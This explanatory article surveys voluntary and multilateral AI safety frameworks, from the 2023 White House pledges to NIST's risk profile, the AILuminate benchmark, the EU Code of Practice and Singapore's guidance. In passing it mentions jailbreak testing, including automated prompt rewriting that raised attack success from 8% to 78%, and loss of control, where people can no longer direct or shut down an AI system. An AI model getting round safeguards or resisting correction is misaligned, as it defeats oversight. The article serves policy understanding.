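# Voluntary and multilateral frameworks for the safety of generative AI models

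## What these frameworks are and where they came from

Frameworks for the safety of generative AI are documents in which companies, industry bodies or governments set out how developers should make their models safe and how outsiders can check the result. A voluntary framework is a published set of safety practices that no law requires a company to follow. A multilateral framework is one that several governments have agreed on, whether or not companies also sign it. Most of these frameworks date from 2023 or later. By then, chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT had many millions of users, and few legislatures had passed laws specifically about such systems.

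### Generative models and the problem of assurance

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound, code or actions in response to instructions. A language model takes in a passage of text, computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats until the answer is complete. It calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights, often billions of them. The developer, the company that trains the model, sets the weights through a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure makes small, repeated adjustments to the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Later rounds of training make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people have rated as helpful and harmless.

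No one writes down what a model will do when a stranger asks it for help with a phishing email. Engineers can look at every weight and still not know, so they have to test the model with prompts, and they can try only a tiny part of what users might ask. If a model works with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^500 possible prompts that are just 100 fragments long (100,000 to the power of 100). Most of those are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, because it usually picks its next word partly at random.

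A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many tasks and build into many products. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model into a product or uses it in its own work. It may connect the model to a mailbox, a web browser or machinery that the developer never saw. Some users will also look for wording that gets round the model's refusals.

All of this makes it difficult to provide assurance, which is evidence, gathered and checked by a stated method, that a model or a company meets a safety claim. Assurance is fairly routine for an electric kettle. The maker knows what the kettle is for, engineers have long had a list of its hazards, and a laboratory can test a few units and generalise to the rest because they are nearly identical and will not change. Nobody has a comparable list of hazards for a generative model, and the developer may update the model next month.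 It is also easier to prove that a model can help with a cyberattack than that it cannot. One successful attempt is proof, but a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies conceded that evaluation (testing what a model can do or tends to do) is "an open area of scientific inquiry" and that weaknesses may survive "even after robust red-teaming", in which people or programs try hard to make the model misbehave. This partly explains why the frameworks deal more with the conduct of companies than with measurable properties of the product. Outsiders can find out whether a company let independent experts test a model before release much more easily than they can establish whether the model is safe.

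### Five kinds of instrument

These frameworks are more usefully distinguished by who wrote them and what happens to signatories that ignore them than by their labels. News reports use the words "principles", "commitments", "codes" and "rules" almost interchangeably.

A statement of principle sets out values. Anyone can write one, and foundations and groups of governments often do. It contains few duties precise enough to break, so a company that endorses one risks little more than embarrassment later.

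In a company pledge, named companies promise to take specific actions, often after a government has brokered the wording. The main sanction for breaking a pledge is again bad publicity. The pledge itself creates no penalty, though a company that breaks a public promise could in principle face legal trouble under American consumer-protection law, which prohibits deceptive claims.

Codes of conduct are usually longer and address a whole class of companies, including those that had no part in the drafting. In 2023, the Group of Seven governments (G7) wrote the Hiroshima code for developers of advanced AI. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice at the European Commission's invitation. Both codes are voluntary, but a company can use the European one to show that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act.

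Technical standards come from specialist bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI in enough detail for an auditor to check whether a company follows it. A standard becomes binding when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in law. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) roughly fits this category, although it is guidance rather than a standard that a company can pass or fail. The World Economic Forum's Presidio AI Framework, which assigns safeguards to the stages of a model's life, also roughly fits.

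Law is the only one of the five that a company cannot decline. Legislatures write it, and an authority or a court can impose penalties under it, as with the EU AI Act. Executive orders in the United States are harder to classify. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, instructs federal agencies but only makes requests of AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's aim as more voluntary oversight, without licensing or mandatory clearance before release.

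### Chronology

- May 2023: The G7 governments opened the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency. They published its code of conduct that October.
- July and September 2023: The White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies and then from eight more.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.
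- May 2024: At the Seoul summit sixteen companies, among them Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. As Nordot reported, they agreed to publish documents explaining how they would measure the risks of their models.
- February 2025: At the Paris summit 58 countries signed a declaration on open and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom did not.
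- February 2026: India hosted the next summit in the series, in New Delhi.
- June 2026: Executive Order 14409 asked developers to give the federal government access to certain frontier models for a cybersecurity review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* puts the period at up to thirty days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
- September 2026: Major developers and the White House agreed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its first deadlines fall on 31 December, as reported by LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.
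- December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles.

### The White House pledges of 2023

Later company pledges tend to follow the pattern set in 2023, with a short list of promised activities, a public announcement and no penalty for noncompliance. In May of that year, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the administration announced commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) adds that officials had consulted twenty other governments and wanted the pledges to complement the Hiroshima Process. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined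 in a second round on 12 September, according to the copy of that day's fact sheet on Longterm Wiki.

The companies made eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The September text gives the detail.

Under safety, the companies promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team every major public release of a new model. They agreed to examine whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, can find or exploit software vulnerabilities, can copy itself, or discriminates, and what it can do when connected to tools or physical systems. The second safety commitment was to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments. The companies would set up or join a forum to develop common standards and share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

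On security, the companies promised to guard the weights of unreleased models as they would their most valuable trade secrets, limit access to staff who need it, and have a programme to detect insider threats. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. The companies also agreed to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report unsafe behaviour, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty schemes.

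The four commitments on trust varied in precision. The most technical was to develop watermarks or provenance data for AI-generated sound and images, along with tools for checking whether an item came from the company's system. It did not cover text or the default voices of AI assistants. The companies also promised a public report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and adversarial testing results. They said they would prioritize research on bias, discrimination and privacy. The last commitment, a worthy aim but hardly a safety measure, was to build frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education about AI.

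Where a July commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The copy in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier. The model-specific promises therefore did not cover the systems people were using that summer, or any new model that only matched the best of its rivals. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Under the July wording, companies like Adobe and Salesforce, which had nothing near the industry frontier, would have promised very little.

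The commitments left much else open. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would test their models before release anyway, and that the commitment did not specify what the testing would look like or who would do it. The September text does not define a "major" or "significant" release. The red-teaming promise does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and companies could leave dangerous-capability results out of their reports if they judged that publishing them would be irresponsible. Given the later history of such frameworks, I think the biggest omission is that no test result obliges a company to hold a model back, and no outside body has the job of checking whether the companies kept their word.

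The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, but President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes. In December 2026 the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was still asking Congress to legislate immediately, LaCasse reports.

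### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest framework is a statement of principles, much looser than the White House pledges. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. According to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026), those present included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sarah Friar of OpenAI, UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan and people from Anthropic. The Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential talks over the autumn and published ten principles on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace.

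Constantin (2026) summarises all ten principles in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. They present AI as an engine of human progress and caution at the frontier as common sense. Under the principles, AI must serve people and the environment, those with power over it should answer for it, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply to both the physical and digital worlds. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should widen access to fulfilling work and education.

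Each principle comes with some practical implications. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, gives the example of a right to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. That right is concrete enough for a critic to cite when a company fails to provide it, but "prudence at the frontier" comes with no test or threshold for telling a prudent release from a reckless one.

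In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits against which people might judge their choices. Thesis9 adds that the principles carry no penalties and that no body checks compliance.

Press accounts disagree on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, wrote of signatories and named Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among them. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), described the guidelines as "developed with" the companies, and Faisal states that the guidelines carry no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation names no signatories but refers to people who contributed, including participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.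 The King's Foundation, the charity based at Dumfries House, similarly thanks those who attended the summit and contributed (D'Cruz, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, 2026).

The organisers' wording is the better evidence, since they would have had every reason to advertise signatures. OpenAI came closest to a corporate endorsement when George Osborne, who heads its work with governments, said "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles". Hassabis called them an "important initiative", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), but this praise does not commit Google to them. The public record shows that people from six named companies took part in the discussions, but there is no published proof that any of the companies formally signed. Thesis9 makes the main practical argument for the text, which is that campaigners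 and regulators can later quote it back at the companies. The lack of proof weakens that argument, because a company may reply that it only took part in a conversation.

### The main frameworks

| Framework | Author | Date | Whom it addresses | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | January 2023 | Organisations that design, build or use AI | Voluntary guidance |
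| White House commitments | Biden administration and companies | July and September 2023 | Fifteen companies in the first two rounds | Voluntary pledge |
| Hiroshima code | G7 governments | October 2023 | Developers of advanced AI | Voluntary code |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | November 2023 | Governments | Non-binding statement |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | December 2023 | Organisations that build, provide or use AI | Voluntary standard, open to certification |
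| Presidio AI Framework | World Economic Forum | January 2024 | Developers, deployers and others along the model's life | Voluntary guidance |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korean governments with companies | May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first signing | Voluntary pledge |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | In force from August 2024, duties phased in | Providers and deployers of AI in the EU market | Binding law |
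| Paris Declaration | Governments at the Paris summit | February 2025 | Governments | Non-binding statement |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Voluntary code, usable to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Executive Order 14409 | US President | June 2026 | Federal agencies, with requests to developers | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies |
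| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | White House and developers | September 2026 | Major frontier developers | Pledge with deadlines, no known penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation with contributors | December 2026 | Companies and governments | Statement of principle, no legal force |

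## How the frameworks classify risks

Most of these frameworks rest on a list of risks. Developers write tests for those risks, make staff responsible for them and report on them. A harm missing from the list can therefore go undetected without anyone breaking a rule. In the White House pledges of 2023, for instance, companies promised to red-team their models, testing whether they could help with weapons or hacking, copy themselves, or discriminate. A company could keep that promise without ever measuring how often its model invents facts.

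The lists come in three broad types: catalogues of every kind of risk, catalogues of harmful content, and short lists of severe risks. They also differ in whether they cover hazards or risks. Engineers use "hazard" for a possible source of harm and "risk" for the combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) catalogues hazards in what chatbots write and does not estimate how often people are harmed. The US standards body NIST catalogues risks but does not quantify them.

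### NIST's catalogue of twelve risks

The fullest official catalogue is the Generative AI Profile, which NIST published in July 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. A profile applies the general framework to one technology or setting. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which carries the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, the agency defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

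- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Confabulation: false content that a model presents confidently, which most people call hallucination.
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content: easier production of threats, incitement and hateful material, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm.
- Data privacy: leaks or unauthorised use of personal data, and attempts to work out whom anonymous data describe.
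- Environmental impacts: damage to ecosystems from the computing power that models consume.
- Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
- Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much or too little, treating it as human or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
- Information integrity: cheaper production of content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns.
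- Information security: easier cyberattacks by means of AI, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves.
- Intellectual property: unauthorised copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content: synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without their consent.
- Value chain and component integration: datasets, models and software from suppliers that nobody has properly vetted or can trace.

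These categories overlap because some name a type of harm, some its source and some the thing at risk. A fake nude photograph of a real woman is abusive content, and arguably also a privacy violation and an information integrity problem. NIST suggests sorting the twelve categories into technical failures, misuse by people and effects on society, but it puts data privacy under all three.

The profile lists a little over 200 suggested actions, which NIST arranges under the four functions of the parent framework. Govern covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities. Map covers working out where and how people will use a system and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers acting on the results. Each action has a code and one or more tags that name the risks it addresses. For example, MS-2.5-003, the third action under Measure 2.5, is to check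 the sources and citations in a system's output, and its tag is confabulation.

A company worried about copyright can therefore collect everything with the intellectual property tag. Under Govern, it would align its development with copyright law. Under Map, it would set up a process for answering infringement claims, and under Measure it would compile statistics on those claims and takedown requests. Under Manage, it would take reasonable steps to stop the model from reproducing particular training data, such as plagiarised or licensed text.

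About seventy of NIST's suggested actions are tagged for information integrity, eighteen for confabulation and only four for environmental impacts. All four environmental actions fall under Measure and involve identifying who and what might be affected, estimating energy and water use, and checking carbon offsets. NIST suggests nothing under Manage for reducing that consumption. The counts are uneven because the working group behind the profile confined itself to governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from), and provenance bears mostly on information integrity.

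NIST also left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems, because it wanted existing evidence for each entry. It therefore omitted loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It mentioned labour markets only in passing, as an example of an effect that reaches beyond any single system.

More than two years later, the twelve risks appear to be unchanged. In June 2026, NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that the framework was under revision, but the 2024 profile was still the only generative AI profile there. An April 2026 concept note concerned a separate profile for critical infrastructure. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The draft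 keeps the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

### MLCommons' catalogue of harmful content

MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium, built its list for the much narrower purpose of comparing chatbots' replies to a standard set of prompts, the AILuminate benchmark. The categories therefore describe what a chatbot might write in a single reply. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, people from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of universities and other organisations have taken part in the working group.

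The standard has twelve hazard categories in three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons, which here means CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives. The nonphysical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which are harmful in some products and wanted in others. A company applying the standard may leave out a contextual category that is irrelevant to its product, but it must test for all twelve to get an official grade.

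For each category, Ghosh and colleagues define which replies are acceptable. A chatbot may describe a violent crime, but its reply must not enable, encourage or endorse one. Defamation requires a statement that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. There are exceptions for fiction, so a character in a story may urge his accomplice to rob a bank. Raters judge the reply regardless of how offensive the prompt was, and they generally accept common knowledge.

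Such concrete definitions make large-scale testing possible. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category. Half are prompts a naive user might write, and half are from someone who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

A panel of AI models judges each reply, and MLCommons converts the share of violations into a grade. The scoring is less precise than the definitions. For example, if a prompt meant to elicit defamation produces instructions for fraud, the violation counts against the defamation score.

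Assessing replies one at a time also excludes some risks. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the benchmark excludes bias because detecting it takes a longer context or repeated interactions. For example, a letter of recommendation for a woman may look fair until someone compares it with a hundred letters for men. Ghosh and colleagues class environmental impact as "untestable", which is true of a test that covers only text.

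MLCommons has moved towards testing every risk category it lists. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) described thirteen categories but tests for only seven of them. Version 1.0 had twelve categories, all with tests. By May 2026 MLCommons had added further languages and separate tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), but it still had twelve categories.

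### The short list of severe risks

The narrowest lists include only risks that could cause harm on a very large scale. These are usually CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers who follow the Code must always assess these four risks.

The Code sets a high threshold for each risk. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk covers models that make such an attack or accident significantly easier or worse. Cyber offence covers models that help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure. Loss of control covers models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at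 people who make high-stakes decisions.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a duty for signatories to look beyond the four named risks and list possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Bias or invasion of privacy could meet that definition, but the provider makes the initial judgement. Providers have to examine the four named risks in every case.

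The Code's safety chapter also applies to few companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its drafters gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the models it covered in 2025. Copyright is not among the four risks, but the Code covers it in a separate chapter, according to the text on the same site.

### What each list includes and omits

| Risk | NIST profile | MLCommons categories | Four named risks in the EU Code |
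|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes, with high-yield explosives | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes, under information security | Yes, under nonviolent crimes | Yes, if large and sophisticated |
| Loss of control | No | No | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Partly, under information integrity | No category of its own | Yes |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bias | Yes | No, though hate is a category | No, but possible under the wider duty |
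| Privacy | Yes | Yes, for sensitive details in a reply | No, but possible under the wider duty |
| False statements | Yes, under confabulation and information integrity | Only defamation | No, unless part of large-scale manipulation or under the wider duty |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No, but the Code has a copyright chapter |
| Environmental cost | Yes | No | No, but possible under the wider duty |
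| Effects on work | Passing mention | No | No, but possible under the wider duty |

Only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks appear on all three lists, and even those entries differ in scale. A working recipe for nerve gas would fail the MLCommons test even if the user could have found it in a library. An assessor using the EU Code would ask whether the model made an attack significantly easier.

### A worked example: the wrong dose

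Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a toddler who weighs ten kilograms. A usual single dose is 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 100 to 150 milligrams. The chatbot answers, in a confident tone, that the dose is 300 milligrams.

This is a clear case of confabulation in NIST's catalogue, and the parent's willingness to believe it falls under human-AI configuration. Before release, the developer should have set minimum performance standards and used them to decide whether to release the system (GV-1.3-002). It should not have inferred medical reliability from narrow or anecdotal tests (MS-2.5-001). NIST warns that passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a system is reliable in that profession. After release, the company should monitor for confabulation (MG-4.1-002) and keep a record of errors and near-misses (MG-4.3-002).

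No action under the Map function carries the confabulation tag. A search of that function by tag would therefore miss a suggestion to use fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003), which NIST placed under information integrity. More seriously, NIST sets no acceptable error rate for medical answers. The company sets its own minimum standard, and this chatbot would pass if that standard were lenient.

MLCommons puts health questions under specialised advice. Ghosh and colleagues instruct raters to check whether a reply gives advice and whether it has a disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". The reply with the double dose therefore passes if the chatbot adds "please consult a doctor", while a reply with the correct dose and no disclaimer fails. A reply can also fail for calling a dangerous activity or object categorically safe, but a wrong dose alone does not make that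 claim.

MLCommons acknowledges this gap, and Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not cover. The rule is probably due in part to the cost of expertise, since any careful rater can spot a disclaimer but checking doses takes a pharmacist. The consortium had the same difficulty with suicide and self-harm, and brought in psychiatrists from Stanford to find unacceptable replies that an ordinary rater might miss. A good grade for specialised advice does not give a buyer evidence that the advice is correct.

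Under the EU Code, the wrong dose is none of the four named risks. The chatbot has distorted a belief, but not strategically or by targeting a large population. The error could still fall under the wider duty to consider public health. One bad answer would hardly count as systemic, but if five million parents asked such questions in a year and one answer in a thousand gave a dangerous dose, 5,000 children would be at risk. If the provider recognised this as a systemic risk, it would have to write scenarios for how the harm might occur, estimate its likelihood and severity, and reduce it until the risk was acceptable. It would do none of this under the safety chapter if it judged the error to be an ordinary product defect.

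### The dispute over broad and narrow lists

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code, is among the best-known advocates of giving priority to extreme risks. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned of large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that developers should test specifically for dangerous capabilities and for a model's tendency to use them to cause harm.

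Much of the case rests on irreversibility. A company that discovers its chatbot giving wrong drug doses can correct it, warn users and compensate the injured, and its competitors can learn from the mistake. But nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, and if people lost control of an AI system, they might also lose the means of correcting the error. Trial and error is therefore reasonable for many ordinary defects, but not where the first error could be catastrophic.

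The other argument for focusing on a few risks is that good testing is scarce. Few people can judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a biological weapon, and a shallow test of even one hazard can mislead. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that repeatedly rewrote prompts to get past a model's defences, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A developer that spread its testers across twelve risks might run only the easy version of each test. NIST accepts part of this reasoning, since it lets organisations direct their resources according to the severity and likelihood of each risk.

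Critics answer that the short list offers no assurance about harms that are already happening. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major made this argument in a joint statement in March 2023, replying to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wrote that talk of hypothetical dangers drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the spread of synthetic media that reproduces discrimination. NIST's profile provides some evidence of present harm, citing training datasets that contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse and services producing fake intimate images that had grown into automated businesses. These harms, too, are often irreversible for the person concerned.

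In 2024, the critics' evidence was stronger than the evidence for the most severe risks. NIST reported that language models at the time gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. That finding is too old to settle the matter for current models. It also shows the weakness of including only risks with an established body of evidence, because a framework that does so will tend to add a new danger only after models already pose it.

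Defenders of the short list can argue that courts and regulators already deal with discrimination, privacy and faulty products. This argument is fairly strong in the European Union, where data protection law and the rest of the AI Act apply alongside the Code. It is much weaker where a voluntary framework is the only instrument that covers a harm, and a broad list does more good there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) took the broad approach when it tracked responsible AI. It added environmental sustainability, human agency and people's ability to contest decisions to older headings such as fairness, privacy and factuality.

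However, the length of a risk list alone is a poor measure of how much protection it gives. NIST includes environmental impact among its twelve risks but suggests no action for reducing it, and MLCommons has a category for health advice but doesn't test whether the advice is right. The strongest argument for a short list is that a developer can test every entry properly, though critics can fairly ask who will test the risks it leaves out.

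## Who must put safeguards in place, from training to use

Even after a risk has been named, it can be unclear who should deal with it. Often one company trains a general-purpose model, a second trains it further on specialist text, a third builds a product on the result, and a fourth buys the product for its staff or customers. Each can assume that another has done the checking. If the buyer is a hospital, for example, the developer tested its model without knowing that a hospital would use it, and the hospital knows its patients but has never seen the training data. The firms in between may suppose that a famous developer must have tested its model and that a hospital will test whatever it buys.

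Two voluntary frameworks from the first half of 2024 divide responsibility for safeguards differently. The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), written with IBM Consulting, assigns duties according to the stages of a model's life. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) assigns them to whoever has the control needed to protect users. Singapore set up the foundation to build testing tools for AI, and its government has since issued more detailed guidance.

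### Presidio's phases and guardrails

The Forum complained that nobody had an overview of a model's whole life cycle. Developers agreed that they needed guardrails, the Forum's word for safeguards, but they did not agree on who should install them or when.

Presidio has four main actors. Model creators design, train and release a model, and model adapters tailor it to a task. Model users type prompts into an interface that the creator provides. Application users use the model indirectly, through a product. Validators inside the creator's or adapter's company test the model, and outside auditors may certify it before release.

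The work runs through six phases:

1. Data management: creators choose their data, which may include web pages, copyrighted works and private records, and deal with the legal problems of each source.
2. Building: creators design, train and fine-tune the model, then validate and approve it. The main guardrails are red-teaming and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers train a second model that steers the first.
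3. Release: creators decide how much access to give. They publish documentation and restrict what others may do with the model.
4. Adaptation: adapters assess the intended use, pick a model and a technique, and validate the result. They monitor for drift, meaning that outputs move away from what the adapter expected, and may add a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text or images as AI-generated.
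5. Integration: the adapted model becomes part of an application. The Forum highlights no guardrail here.
6. Use: model users work directly with the creator's hosted model, and depend on what the creator did during building and release.

To keep the paper short, the Forum describes only two guardrails each for building, release and adaptation, and it acknowledges their limits. Red-teamers should try to make the model leak data, invent facts or obey malicious instructions, but they may miss problems that appear only once many people use it. Human feedback can introduce new biases, and paraphrasing a text can make its watermark undetectable.

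The Forum's main recommendation is to "shift left", a software engineering term for moving tests towards the start of a project. Presidio includes three such shifts. Creators run checks while building the model instead of waiting until release, and collect facts about it as they go. At release, they take on work that would otherwise fall to adapters and users, such as setting norms for use and writing thorough documentation. Adapters address the hazards of the intended use before the model goes into an application.

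Timing matters for personal data because people in some countries can demand that a company delete their information. If the information is already in the model's weights, the creator may have to retrain the model at great cost, and an adapter will struggle to keep it out of answers. Leaving it out of the training data would have been far cheaper. But shifting left only adds to later checks and cannot replace them, because nobody can test a model against a hospital's prescribing rules before knowing that a hospital will use it.

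### How release changes who can do what

A creator's choice of release type decides which of these guardrails it can still operate afterwards. The Forum distinguishes five types:

| Release type | What the creator can still do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Control all use and protect data | Very little, with almost no view of how the model works |
| Hosted | Block sensitive requests and track use | Use the model through the creator's interface |
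| API (a connection for other software) | Keep control of the model and support customers | Adapt it to particular uses and look for weaknesses |
| Downloadable | Publish guidance, but hardly monitor use | Modify the model and possibly bypass its guardrails |
| Fully open | Publish guidance, with unclear accountability | Audit, change and copy everything |

Outsiders can inspect an open model most thoroughly, and they can improve its safeguards or remove them. With a closed model, they have to rely on what its creator tells them. The Forum says misuse may become more likely as access widens unless someone keeps vigilant oversight, but it doesn't recommend one type of model over another.

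### Singapore's division by control

Singapore's framework has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. The accountability dimension covers how duties are divided.

The AI Verify Foundation proposes dividing responsibility for AI safeguards the way cloud companies divide it with their customers. When a shop rents servers from Amazon, Amazon secures the buildings and machines, and the shop secures the software and passwords it puts on them. Cloud companies publish tables showing who is responsible for what. The foundation proposes the same for AI, and thinks model developers should take the lead because they know their models best. It suggests indemnities and insurance for what the tables don't cover, including schemes that pay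 out regardless of who was at fault.

The cloud comparison has a weakness that the foundation did not discuss. Amazon's machines and the shop's software are separate layers, so Amazon can repair its machines without touching the shop's software. But a firm that fine-tunes a model changes the weights that the developer trained. If the chatbot then gives dangerous advice, it may be impossible to tell whose layer failed. The foundation recognized that the division would have to differ for open models, but it did not draw up a table for any type of model. It acknowledged in a footnote that the details "will need to be worked out gradually".

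It is more specific about disclosure, and recommends that models have something like the label on packaged food. A developer might disclose the types of training data, computing infrastructure, test results, safety measures, known risks, intended use and treatment of user data. Buyers could then compare models.

### What Singapore has added since

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* ends by calling itself a "first step" and promising guidelines on how to carry it out. Several followed in 2026, mostly from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's regulator for digital services and media.

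Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents at Davos in January, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as sending an email or changing a database, instead of only answering questions. Neither of the 2024 frameworks was written mainly for such systems.

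The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (May 2026), covers a longer supply chain, with companies that provide platforms, tools and finished systems between the model developer and the deployer. The deployer remains accountable for what its agents do, regardless of what the others do. Its contracts should specify each party's duties on security, performance and data protection. If a supplier will not explain how its agent works or provide logs of its actions, the deployer should consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. IMDA also divides duties within the deployer. Leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test, security staff look for attacks, and users report faults.

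On 20 July, Singapore's data protection commission published guidelines on personal data in generative AI. *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes three roles. Model providers document how they protect data, system providers pass on information about their safeguards, and deployers bear primary responsibility for choosing a system that lets them meet their legal duties. The guidelines are advisory, but another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), points out that they interpret binding obligations under Singapore's data protection act.

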